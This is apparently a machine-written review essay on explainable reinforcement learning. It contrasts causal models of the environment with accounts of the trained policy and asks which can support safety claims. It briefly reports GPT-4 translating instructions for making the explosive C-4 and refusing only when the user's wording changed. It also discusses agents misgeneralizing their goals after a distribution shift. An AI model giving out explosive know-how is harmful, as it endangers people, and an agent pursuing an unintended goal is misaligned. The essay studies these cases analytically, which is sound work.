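# Explaining the environment versus explaining the policy: which account of a trained agent can support a safety claim

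## What it means to explain the world and to explain the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Most such agents now contain a neural network, and nobody programs by hand what the network computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

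Explainable reinforcement learning tries to remedy this ignorance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews over 250 papers and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them. For safety, one distinction is more important than most: some methods explain the world the agent acts in, by modelling how actions lead to reward, while others explain the agent, by describing how it picks an action. Both kinds of method can produce the same explanation, such as "it moved right because the coin is on the right", and the explanation sounds equally good from either while the agent does well in familiar surroundings.

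### States, actions and the policy

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for where episodes start, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The transition probabilities are the *environment dynamics*. A reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *policy*, π(a | s), is the trained function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected value of the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t.

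P and R belong to the world, and π belongs to the agent. Describing what causes what also requires a *structural causal model*, which lists variables and gives each one an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus some background noise. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a new value or rule and leaves every other equation unchanged, to see what follows. The notation do(a) means that the action is set to a, rather than observed to be a.

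Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write a Markov decision process in this form. In their treatment, putting an agent in charge is itself an intervention: whatever used to decide the action goes out and π goes in. The policy is therefore one replaceable equation in a larger system. In a stock-keeping example they derive that

P_π(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, do(a)).

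The left side is the chance of s′ when policy π is running and chooses a. The right side is the chance of s′ when someone sets the action to a directly, and π does not appear in it. The transition probabilities are therefore the same under any other policy.

This holds only if no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the next state. In the same example, a human manager first runs the store, and unrecorded operating errors disturb both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. In the manager's logs, an empty store that places no order is full the next day with probability 0.1, but the probability is 0.82 when an outside agent chooses not to order. A trained policy that acts only on the recorded state and its own randomness does not have this problem.

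### Three objects of explanation

An *environment causal model* is a model, separate from the policy, of how actions change the variables of the world and lead to reward. Researchers fit it to logged transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses such models, called action influence models, to answer "why did you do that?" by tracing the causal links from the action to the reward. A wrong prediction of the next state would show that such a model is false, but a surprising choice by the agent would not, because no equation in the model outputs a choice.

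Authors nevertheless often present these models as explanations of the agent. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, criticize an earlier method, which learned a causal graph of the environment, for giving "no insight into the agent's behavior". Their own method traces chains from the agent's action to later rewards, using the policy to supply the actions along the way. The chains show what those actions lead to, but the policy remains a black box. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a clearer case. Its explanatory model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it measures a feature's importance by the average size of the derivative of the next state with respect to that feature. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the predictions correlate with the real transitions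 at 0.9997, which shows that the model predicts the environment very accurately. The policy can affect the importance scores only through the states included in the average.

A *behavioural surrogate* is a simpler model that researchers fit to predict the policy's actions from its inputs, without looking inside the policy. They train it on pairs of observations and actions, and penalise it for predicting the next action wrongly. Many surrogates are decision trees. The VIPER algorithm, for example, trains a tree to imitate a neural policy, and researchers can then check the tree for properties such as stability. What they prove about the tree applies to the network only as far as the two agree.

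In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) are unusually clear about their aim. They want causal graphs that are "behaviorally faithful to the policy over collected trajectories", and they disclaim any recovery of the network's computations. They also leave action influence models out of their comparison because those models explain something different. Their method predicted the agents' actions with 86 to 91 per cent accuracy across four games. But in CartPole an ordinary decision tree with no causal graph was more accurate (94.1 per cent against 91.4), so high accuracy on this test is weak evidence that the arrows in the graph are right.

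A *mechanistic account* describes the internal variables and steps by which the network produces its action. Its data are activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and the results of changing them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two senses of "faithful". An explanation is faithful to behaviour if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is faithful to the computation if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They also include falsifiability in their definition of the field, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes falsifiability as yielding testable predictions.

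What would such a test look like? Suppose someone claims that a pattern of activations represents the position of a coin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take over three conditions from earlier work by Harding:

- Information: the activations correlate with the coin's position well enough for a researcher to read it off them.
- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: copying in the activations from another input makes the network act, predictably, as if the coin were somewhere else.

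The claim is wrong if the edits do not have the predicted effect, but if they do, it has only passed a test under particular conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns that an intervention which changes behaviour on the tested inputs does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also treats faithfulness as relative to a data distribution.

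Some work describes the policy and the world together. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a trained policy's actions while it runs, in robot table tennis among other tasks, and fit a simplified causal model of the effect on total reward. If a robot keeps missing the ball, the model can show the pattern in the misses, but it would be different if either the policy or the table changed.

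### A corridor with a coin

A very small example shows how far apart these explanations can be. Take five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and sees its own position x and the coin's position c. At each step it makes a move m, which is −1 (left) or +1 (right). Reaching the coin pays 1 and ends the episode, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Away from the walls, the whole system is four equations:

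- c = 5 (the coin is always at the right end)
- m = π(x, c) (the policy)
- x′ = x + m (the dynamics)
- r = 1 if x′ = c, and 0 otherwise (the reward)

Policy A moves toward the coin, going right if c is greater than x and left if c is smaller. Policy B always moves right. In training c is 5, which is greater than every x from which the agent still has to move, so A always moves right too. Both policies go through cells 3, 4 and 5 and collect the reward.

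We can fit an environment causal model to each agent's log. Right moves alone could not distinguish x′ = x + m from x′ = x + 1, so we assume each log also contains some random left moves from early in training. The regression then returns x′ = x + m for both agents, which leads to the same explanation of why each moved right: moving right raises the position, the position reaches the coin, and the coin gives a reward. This explanation correctly describes what moving right does in both cases, but it is wrong about why B moved right, since B would have done the same in an empty corridor.

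The surrogate does no better. The action is "right" in every row of data from the trained agents, so a decision tree fitted to that data has a single leaf, "always right", and scores 100 per cent on both agents. The rule "towards the coin" would score the same. Another million episodes with the coin in cell 5 would fit both rules equally well.

Then someone puts the coin in cell 1. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later.

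| With the coin in cell 1 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 5, then against the wall |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Equation x′ = x + m (away from the walls) | holds | holds |
| Surrogate "always right" | fails at the first step | holds |
| Surrogate "towards the coin" | holds | fails at the first step |

The environment causal model still holds after the shift, and it correctly predicts that walking left would now earn reward. But predicting that the agent will walk left requires the further premise that the agent chooses what earns reward, which is true of A and false of B. B's walk to the wrong end is a small example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues, after a shift, a goal other than the one that was rewarded. A larger example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained agents with the coin at the far right and then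 moved it.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently when someone brings a magnet near. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites the general theorem behind this example: for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine what would happen under intervention.

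A mechanistic account could in principle tell A from B while the coin stays in cell 5. A researcher would show the network a doctored picture with the coin in cell 1, record the activations that respond to the coin, and copy them into a run where the coin is in cell 5. A should then turn left and B should carry on. The researcher needs the doctored picture because the coin's position is constant in the training data, and no activation can correlate with a constant, so that data can't be used to test the information condition. But a researcher who has the doctored picture can simply feed it to the network and watch which way it goes, which is easier and, in the corridor, enough. The case for looking inside has to rest on agents with too many possible shifts to try one by one, or on shifts that nobody thought to try.

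### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, have had a similar dispute about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a model's output among its input features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. The dispute was over what to assume about the features not yet revealed. The *observational* version infers them from the known ones, using the correlations in the data. The *interventional* version sets the known features and draws the rest as if they were unrelated to the known ones.

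In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that explaining a model can give a different answer from explaining the data. Their example is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but never receives body mass index. Interventional Shapley values give body mass index no credit, while observational values give it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Critics of observational values say it is plainly wrong to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Critics of interventional values object that breaking the correlations between features means testing the model on impossible data points.

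Chen and colleagues hold that neither version is right in general, and give two cases. In the first, a bank's model turns down loan applicants who want to know what to change. Resetting the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those that the observational values ranked highest, because the observational values spread credit over features that the model may not use. Here the explanation should be true to the model. In the second, biologists want to know which genes drive the response to a drug. When a simulated response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational values recovered more of the real causes from a sparse model, which tends to keep only one gene from each correlated group. The biologists do not care which gene the model kept, so the explanation should be true to the data.

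The same reasoning applies to agents. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a robot arm swings left needs to understand the dynamics, whichever policy controls the arm, while an inspector who has to approve the robot needs to understand the policy. If anything, the gap between explaining the world and explaining the model is wider in reinforcement learning. Computing either kind of Shapley value requires running the model being explained, but a researcher can fit a causal model of the environment to logs and interpret it without ever querying the policy.

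An attribution that is true to the model can still miss how the model would respond to inputs that never varied in the data. In the corridor, policy A's rule depends on the coin's position, but interventional Shapley values computed on A's training data give that position zero. The coin is always in cell 5 in that data, so the method draws cell 5 even when the position is hidden, and revealing it changes nothing.

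### Four safety claims

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of its claims can go much further beyond the evidence than others, and for a trained agent four of them need separate treatment.

1. What an action will cause. "From cell 3, a left move ends in cell 2." This concerns the dynamics alone and holds whichever policy is in charge.
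2. How the agent behaves in familiar situations. "With the coin in cell 5, it goes right." This is true of A and of B, and a surrogate fitted to either will bear it out.
3. How the agent behaves after a named shift. "With the coin in cell 1, it goes left." This is true of A and false of B, and no log from training can decide it, though one trial with the coin moved will.
4. What the agent is aiming at. "It is after the coin." This covers every shift at once, including those nobody has named. The trial with the coin in cell 1 rules out B, but it does not rule out a policy that heads for any yellow object, and that policy will look exactly like A until something else yellow turns up in the corridor.

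## Causal models of the environment and how they were tested on people

People who watch an agent usually ask why it did one thing and not another. Madumal and colleagues built action influence models to answer that question, aiming to explain "the agent's behaviour based on the knowledge of how actions influence the environment". Their explanations therefore depend heavily on how the method connects knowledge about the environment to the agent's behaviour.

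### From a hand-drawn graph to an answer

Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player constructs buildings, trains soldiers and tries to destroy the other's base. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines, and attack. It observes nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots (S), barracks (B) and army units (Aₙ). Barracks produce marines, and the number of supply depots limits how many marines a player can have.

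A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which and labels each arrow with the action that causes the effect. For example, arrows labeled "train marines" run from depots and barracks to army size. Other arrows run from army size to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. These last two variables have no outgoing arrows, and Madumal and colleagues define such variables as reward variables.

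Each variable then gets one equation for every action that affects it. The equation for army size under "train marines" takes S and B as inputs and returns the new army size. While the agent trains, the program stores every transition and fits the equations by regression. A transition in which the agent trained marines updates only the "train marines" equations. This is much easier than learning a full model of the game, because a person has already specified which variables affect which, and the equations only have to be accurate enough for explanations.

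To answer "why did you do that?", the program starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. A long chain would overwhelm the listener, so the program keeps only the action's immediate effect, the reward variables, and the variables just before them. To answer "why not?", it works out a second chain for the action the person had expected and reports where the two chains differ.

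Suppose the agent has built a supply depot and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The game has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, with 10 enemy units and 7 buildings destroyed. The program uses the causal model to derive a second state in which barracks would have been the right choice. This state matches the real one except that it has 3 depots. The program keeps only the difference in the number of depots, S = 1 versus S = 3, and a template turns it into an English explanation that a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, "as the goal is to have more Destroyed Units" and destroyed buildings.

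A newcomer to the game learns something from this. But the idea that the agent would have built barracks if there had been three depots comes from the causal model alone. The program never gives the agent a state with three depots to see whether it builds barracks.

### Where the policy comes in

Take a variable X, and write X(s′) for its value in state s′. With enough data, a regression on the transitions in which the agent took action a converges to the average next value of X:

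F_{X,a}(s) = E[X′ | s, a] = Σ_{s′} X(s′) P(s′ | s, a).

The right side contains only the transition probabilities, which are the same under any policy. The policy determines how often each state-action pair appears in the log, which affects how quickly the estimate converges but not the value it converges to. Two agents that try the same state-action pairs will end up with the same equations, even if one plays well and the other badly.

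The goal in the answer also comes from outside the agent, since it is the label on the end points of a graph that a person drew. If training had gone wrong and produced an agent that built depots for no further purpose, the viewer would still read that the goal was to destroy units and buildings. The policy contributes only the action in the question, so an agent that chose its buildings at random would get the same reason for the same action in the same state.

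This argument requires two conditions, one of which is that the regression can represent the true relation. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, its slope depends on where the data lie. For example, if the true relation is x′ = x², the fitted slope is 1 when the agent spreads its time evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and 9 when it does so between x = 4 and x = 5. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge a strong linearity assumption in their StarCraft experiment, so their equations may well depend partly on which states their agent visited.

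The equations must also include whatever the policy reacts to, if it affects the outcome. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the error that results from leaving it out. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal chances. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. A model that predicts reward from the actions alone should value a hug at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But suppose the agent sees which bear it has met, and hugs nine in ten teddy bears and one in ten grizzlies. Then 90 per cent of its logged hugs are with teddy bears, and the fitted value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

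Here the agent's policy has affected the model and made it wrong about the forest. The model also explains little about the policy, since readers can't tell from the number 0.85 that the agent looks at the bear first. A StarCraft agent that attacked only weak enemies would cause the same error in any graph that left out enemy strength.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict an agent's next action, because they reasoned that a model that can't would be useless to a person. An action influence model has no equation for the action, so they added a rule. The program uses each equation to predict its variable's next value, finds the variable with the largest absolute change from its present value, and predicts the action attached to that variable's equation. They justify the rule by assuming that the agent will try to follow the optimal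 policy and will take the action with the biggest impact.

They call this an approximation, but the method relies heavily on it. It assumes that the agent chooses rewarding actions, and the test cannot check that assumption separately from the equations. The rule is also crude because it uses absolute change, which counts a loss as much as a gain. In the corridor with the coin, both moves change the position by 1, so the rule could not choose between them.

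The predictions were most accurate for the StarCraft agent, at 94.7 per cent, and least accurate for a simulated two-legged walker, at about 57 per cent. The method does not handle the walker's continuous actions well. The published table does not include the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action. Without that baseline, even 94.7 per cent is hard to interpret, because an agent that nearly always takes the same action is easy to predict without a model.

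Madumal and colleagues write in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the equations model the environment and not the policy. Explanations built on them can therefore give a viewer reasons in favour of an action, but not what made the agent take it. To address this, they trained a small decision tree on the agent's own choices as a behavioural surrogate, with as many leaves as the agent has actions. The tree supplies the reasons for a choice, and the causal graph removes those that do not lie on a path from the action to the reward.

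| Task | Environment equations (best of three regressions) | Small tree fitted to the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree predicts better on all six tasks, though by less than a point in LunarLander. This is unsurprising because only the tree learned from the agent's choices.

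### What viewers learned

For their first human study, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five clips of the StarCraft agent. One group got no explanation, another read which variable an action was likely to increase, and the other two got causal explanations, one plain and one more detailed. Participants then watched eight more clips and predicted the agent's next action each time. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, so the maximum was 16 and answering "I don't know" throughout would score 8.

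The group given plain causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly higher than the group given no explanations (8.53, p = 0.006) and the group given relevant-variable explanations (8.97, p = 0.034). The group given detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

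So the explanations did help people predict the agent, but they may have done so by teaching them the game rather than the agent's policy. Participants rated their own StarCraft experience at 2 out of 5 on average, and those who saw no explanations scored barely more than they would have by answering that they didn't know every time. Someone who learns that marines need barracks can predict the next move of any sensible player. Half of the test clips showed behaviour that viewers had not seen explained, but they could still work out the answer by combining causal chains from earlier clips. A clip in which the agent did something that made no sense in the game would have better tested whether they understood the policy.

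The follow-up study, with 90 people, gives weaker support to the plain causal explanations. Its three scenarios were a battle, a rescue, and a building task that the participant shared with the agent. Causal explanations raised the share of correct answers in the battle from 38 to 53 per cent, which was significant on one of the two tests reported (p = 0.019) but not on the other (p = 0.056). The gains in the rescue (62 to 71 per cent) and the shared task (46 to 50 per cent) were not significant.

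The new "distal" explanations combine the surrogate tree and the causal graph with a forecast of a later action that the current one enables, such as an attack after training marines. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that they did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but clearly beat plain causal explanations only in the shared task, by 81 per cent to 50. The question in that scenario was "What would you do next?", which a person can answer well by understanding the task.

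### Learned graphs and simulated futures

Drawing the graph by hand takes an expert who knows how the environment works. Yu and colleagues learn it from data instead. They consider every arrow from a current state variable or action to a variable at the next step, and keep it only if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. A neural network then estimates how much each input matters under a given action. The program traces chains from action to reward through this graph, simulating the trained policy for the later steps.

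In an artificial environment built to contain misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3 per cent of the true dependencies. The graphs learned from data from agents at work, however, were missing some dependencies, and Yu and colleagues did not treat these omissions consistently. In a StarCraft task about producing marines, the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers earn more money. They reasonably concluded that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for the connection to show.

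In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the learned graph had no arrow leading to the variable for coming to rest. They again noted that the policy had given too few opportunities to discover the variable's causes, but this time they added that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy". That conclusion does not follow, because an agent might rarely come to rest either because its choices have nothing to do with resting or because it tries to land and misses. The policy affects the learned graph because it determines what the log contains, but an event's rarity in the log is poor evidence of what the policy takes into account.

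### Running the model backwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations designed for users who cannot retrain a robot but may be able to rearrange the room. The agent already learns a forward world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and trains its policy inside that model. The paper adds a reverse world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, to predict the earlier state. The user names the action they had expected, and the reverse model generates a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take it.

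The equations of an action influence model do not depend on the policy, but a reverse model does. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, derive it as

P_π(s | s′, a) = [π(a | s) / π̄(a | s′)] × [d_π(s) / d_π(s′)] × P(s′ | s, a).

Here d_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, and π̄(a | s′) is the probability that a was the last action, given that the agent has arrived in s′. The state an agent probably came from depends on its policy, so the formula still depends on the policy even when the action is known.

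The generated picture is not necessarily a correct account of the policy. The user wants a state in which the agent would choose a, but the reverse model gives states that often came before a. Suppose action a leads to s′ with certainty from two states, u and v. The agent spends 90 per cent of its time in u, where it takes action a one time in five, and 10 per cent in v, where it always takes a. The probability that the agent is in u and takes a is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and for v it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The reverse model therefore gives u a probability of 64 per cent and v 36 per cent, although the agent usually does something else in u. Feeding the generated state back into the policy would show whether the agent takes the expected action there, but Singh and colleagues report only results about people.

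Seventy participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world that someone had tampered with. They had to identify which of four objects had changed and which of four descriptions matched the change, so a random guess would be right one time in sixteen. Participants who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for those who saw only the video and snapshots of the failed run. The first group also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer.

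Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted their agents to one unchanging layout, so the pictures showed roughly what that layout looked like before the tampering. Participants could solve the task by spotting what had changed. An ordinary screenshot from training might have helped just as much, but no group received one.

The hardest scenario is also the most interesting for understanding the policy. The agent failed because someone had removed an object that it had come to depend on, even though the recipe did not need it. Knowing how to make coffee does not help people explain this failure. Ten of the 37 people with pictures found the answer, compared with one of the 33 without them.

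### Graphs of play and disturbed actions

Zhang and colleagues, whose CausalXRL graphs are surrogates for behaviour, criticise action influence models for a different reason. In a game with many units, the arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always there, because attacking is all those units can do, so a viewer learns little from it beyond what is already on the screen. Their graphs for the strategy game MicroRTS therefore leave out individual actions and connect the numbers of units of each type. For every pair of variables, they use regression to estimate how the level of one affects the change in the other, with the rest held fixed, and they draw an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects have the same sign.

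Leaving out the action brings the policy back in. If ΔX is the change in a variable, then

E_π[ΔX | s] = Σ_a π(a | s) E[ΔX | s, a],

and a different policy gives a different average. The opponent's choices enter in the same way. The graph therefore describes how this agent plays this game against this opponent, but an arrow does not show which of the three it comes from. More barracks lead to more light units partly because only barracks can produce them and partly because this agent uses its barracks that way.

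Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs on eight experienced strategy players by asking them to predict what would happen a few steps later. The players got 8 of 8 questions right with the graph, and 4 of 8 when they could instead look back through earlier states and see Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues call the test exploratory, and it is too small to show much more than that the players could use the graphs, though one player needed help to see that a loop of negative arrows between two unit types meant a trade-off and not a contradiction.

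Kekić and colleagues come closer to explaining the policy itself by disturbing its actions at random. They look for one summary variable, computed from all the states and actions of an episode, that accounts for how these disturbances change the total reward. For one class of systems with additive noise, they prove that if an exact summary exists, it is unique except for its scale and an added constant.

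The best example in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. The paper's method revealed that one policy did better swinging clockwise than counterclockwise. According to the conference slides, its average reward was −28.01 from starts at the bottom right and −30.38 from starts at the bottom left. The pendulum is symmetrical and the starting positions are evenly spread, so the difference must come from the policy rather than the physics. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing that the environment is symmetrical, but it doesn't require looking inside the network.

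In robot table tennis, the method showed that balls towards the outer edge of the table were harder for the robot to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this. The arm may be unable to reach those balls in time, or the policy may have learned to reach for them badly, and the summary variable does not separate these causes. Running a second policy on the same arm would help separate them. Until someone does, the account describes the policy and the environment together.

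### Does an agent share the model it learned from?

There are good reasons to explain agents by their environments. People often need to know the consequences of an action more than anything else. A viewer who asks why the agent built a depot may only want to know what depots are for. Training also selects actions by their consequences, so when a competent agent acts in a familiar situation, the consequences of its action are a reasonable first guess at why it acted.

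Yu and colleagues have a stronger argument. Their causal model is accurate enough to train the agent on, and agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on ordinary dense models. Because the agent learns from the same model that generates the explanations, they argue that the explanations become "more faithful to the agent's intention". This is a claim about what the agent's network computes, which is much stronger than claiming that the explanations match its behaviour.

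During training, the model simulates a few steps of experience, and a standard algorithm adjusts the policy network towards the actions that earned more reward. Afterwards the policy maps states to actions without using the model. Training this way does not guarantee that the policy acts for the reasons the model gives, because a policy can learn a shortcut even from an exact model. If the coin is always in cell 5 of the corridor, an exact model would train a policy that always moves right just as readily as one that moves toward the coin.

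*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) argues for causal models using the video game Pong, where a standard agent can reach the maximum score while relying on the position of the opponent's paddle. An agent that acted on the causal relation between the ball and its own paddle would still return the ball if the opponent began to move differently. This is a good argument for building agents that use a causal model when they act, but the fact that someone has extracted a causal model from the game is no reason to think that an agent uses it.

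A result about model-based training makes the gap more precise. Many algorithms improve an estimate v of future reward by the Bellman update, which sets the value of a state to

Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

The update uses the transition probabilities only to average the value function v over the next states. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Suppose a door leads to a red room in one model and a blue room in another, and both rooms are worth 5. An agent that learns by these updates learns the same thing from either model, but an explanation based on the first would mention a red room. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until only an exact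 model is left, though training on one task seldom comes near that point.

Some designs tie prediction and action together more closely. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes robot controllers that learn to predict future images from the same internal features that produce the action. Errors in the predicted future change those features during training, so the features probably hold some information about consequences. But the action branch never receives the predicted future, and the robot skips the prediction when it acts. Finding out whether the action depends on that information requires intervening on the activations. If an agent instead runs its model when deciding and picks the action with the best predicted result, the model is part of how it chooses.

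Researchers can also try to infer an agent's model instead of assuming that it matches their own. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) takes the agent's estimates of future reward for each action, its policy and the reward function, and solves for the transition probabilities that would make them consistent. The recovered model can be informative about the agent even if it is wrong about the world. It is closer to the real environment when the agent has more goals, a larger network and better performance. The number of goals matters because each goal gives only one equation per state and action, while there are as many unknown probabilities as possible next states. With few goals, very different models fit the same agent equally well. For ordinary reinforcement learning, there is a proof that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcomes after training.

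## What theory says can be learned about a policy from outside

That proof comes from *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020), which concerns agents that learn a *Q-value* for every action in every state. A Q-value estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Yau and colleagues ask which future states went into the estimate, and call these the agent's intended outcome. They do not try to explain the computations inside the network.

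### Equal values, different futures

In an example from Yau and colleagues, an agent starts at a fork and can go up or down. Either way it reaches a second fork, where one action gives a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The start has a value of 2 by either route, and an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily may settle on either. Someone who has only that value cannot tell which route produced it. Yau and colleagues conclude that when a Markov decision process has more than one optimal policy, no method is guaranteed to recover the intended outcome from the trained values.

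The example is weaker than the conclusion, because an observer could watch which way the agent goes. The ambiguity is harder to resolve when the agent may have learned something false. Suppose its Q-value for opening a door is 5. It may have learned that the door always gives a reward of 5, or that it gives 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Opening the door many times will show what rewards it gives, but not which of these the agent learned.

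Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because its training had given too much weight to going bust. Playing the game forward from the same hand can't reveal this mistake, because it shows what would really happen.

### Recording the expectation during training

Their remedy is to save the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a *belief map* H(s, a), a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state-action pair later, with later visits counting for less. The two updates have the same form:

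Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 at (s, a) and 0 elsewhere. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and both tables start at zero, then multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly Q(s, a) at every stage of training. This follows by induction, because the sum and Q(s, a) are equal at the start and each update changes them in the same way.

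In the corridor with the coin in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, the finished map for moving right from cell 3 contains 1 for (cell 3, right) and 0.9 for (cell 4, right). Only the second step earns a reward, so the Q-value is 0.9. But an agent that learned policy A, which goes towards the coin, could have the same map as one that learned policy B, which always goes right, because both earned their rewards on the same walk. The map therefore shows which future steps the value came from, but not which feature of the current state the agent responds to.

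The guarantee also fails for deep Q-learning, where neural networks replace the tables, because networks start from random weights instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues found that the method still gave useful pictures. But here the belief map is a second network trained alongside the first, and an inspector who receives only the finished agent can't reconstruct it.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

An inspector can still run new experiments, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an outsider can test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage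 alone, so he intended to get it. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

To apply this to a trained agent, an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. The proof by Yau and colleagues does not apply to this test because the test uses more than the trained values. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with the intentions in the agent's own model of the world if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

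Without that assumption, the test can give the wrong result, as one of their own examples shows. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Fixing the outcome changed the behaviour, so a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to spread that knowledge. More likely, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about.

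### Agents that cope with many shifts

The assumption that an agent responds well to interventions is strong, but it lets us infer much more than the agent's intentions. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment. The researcher knows the utility function. Each shift is an intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. Shifts can also be random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which mixture applies, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger.

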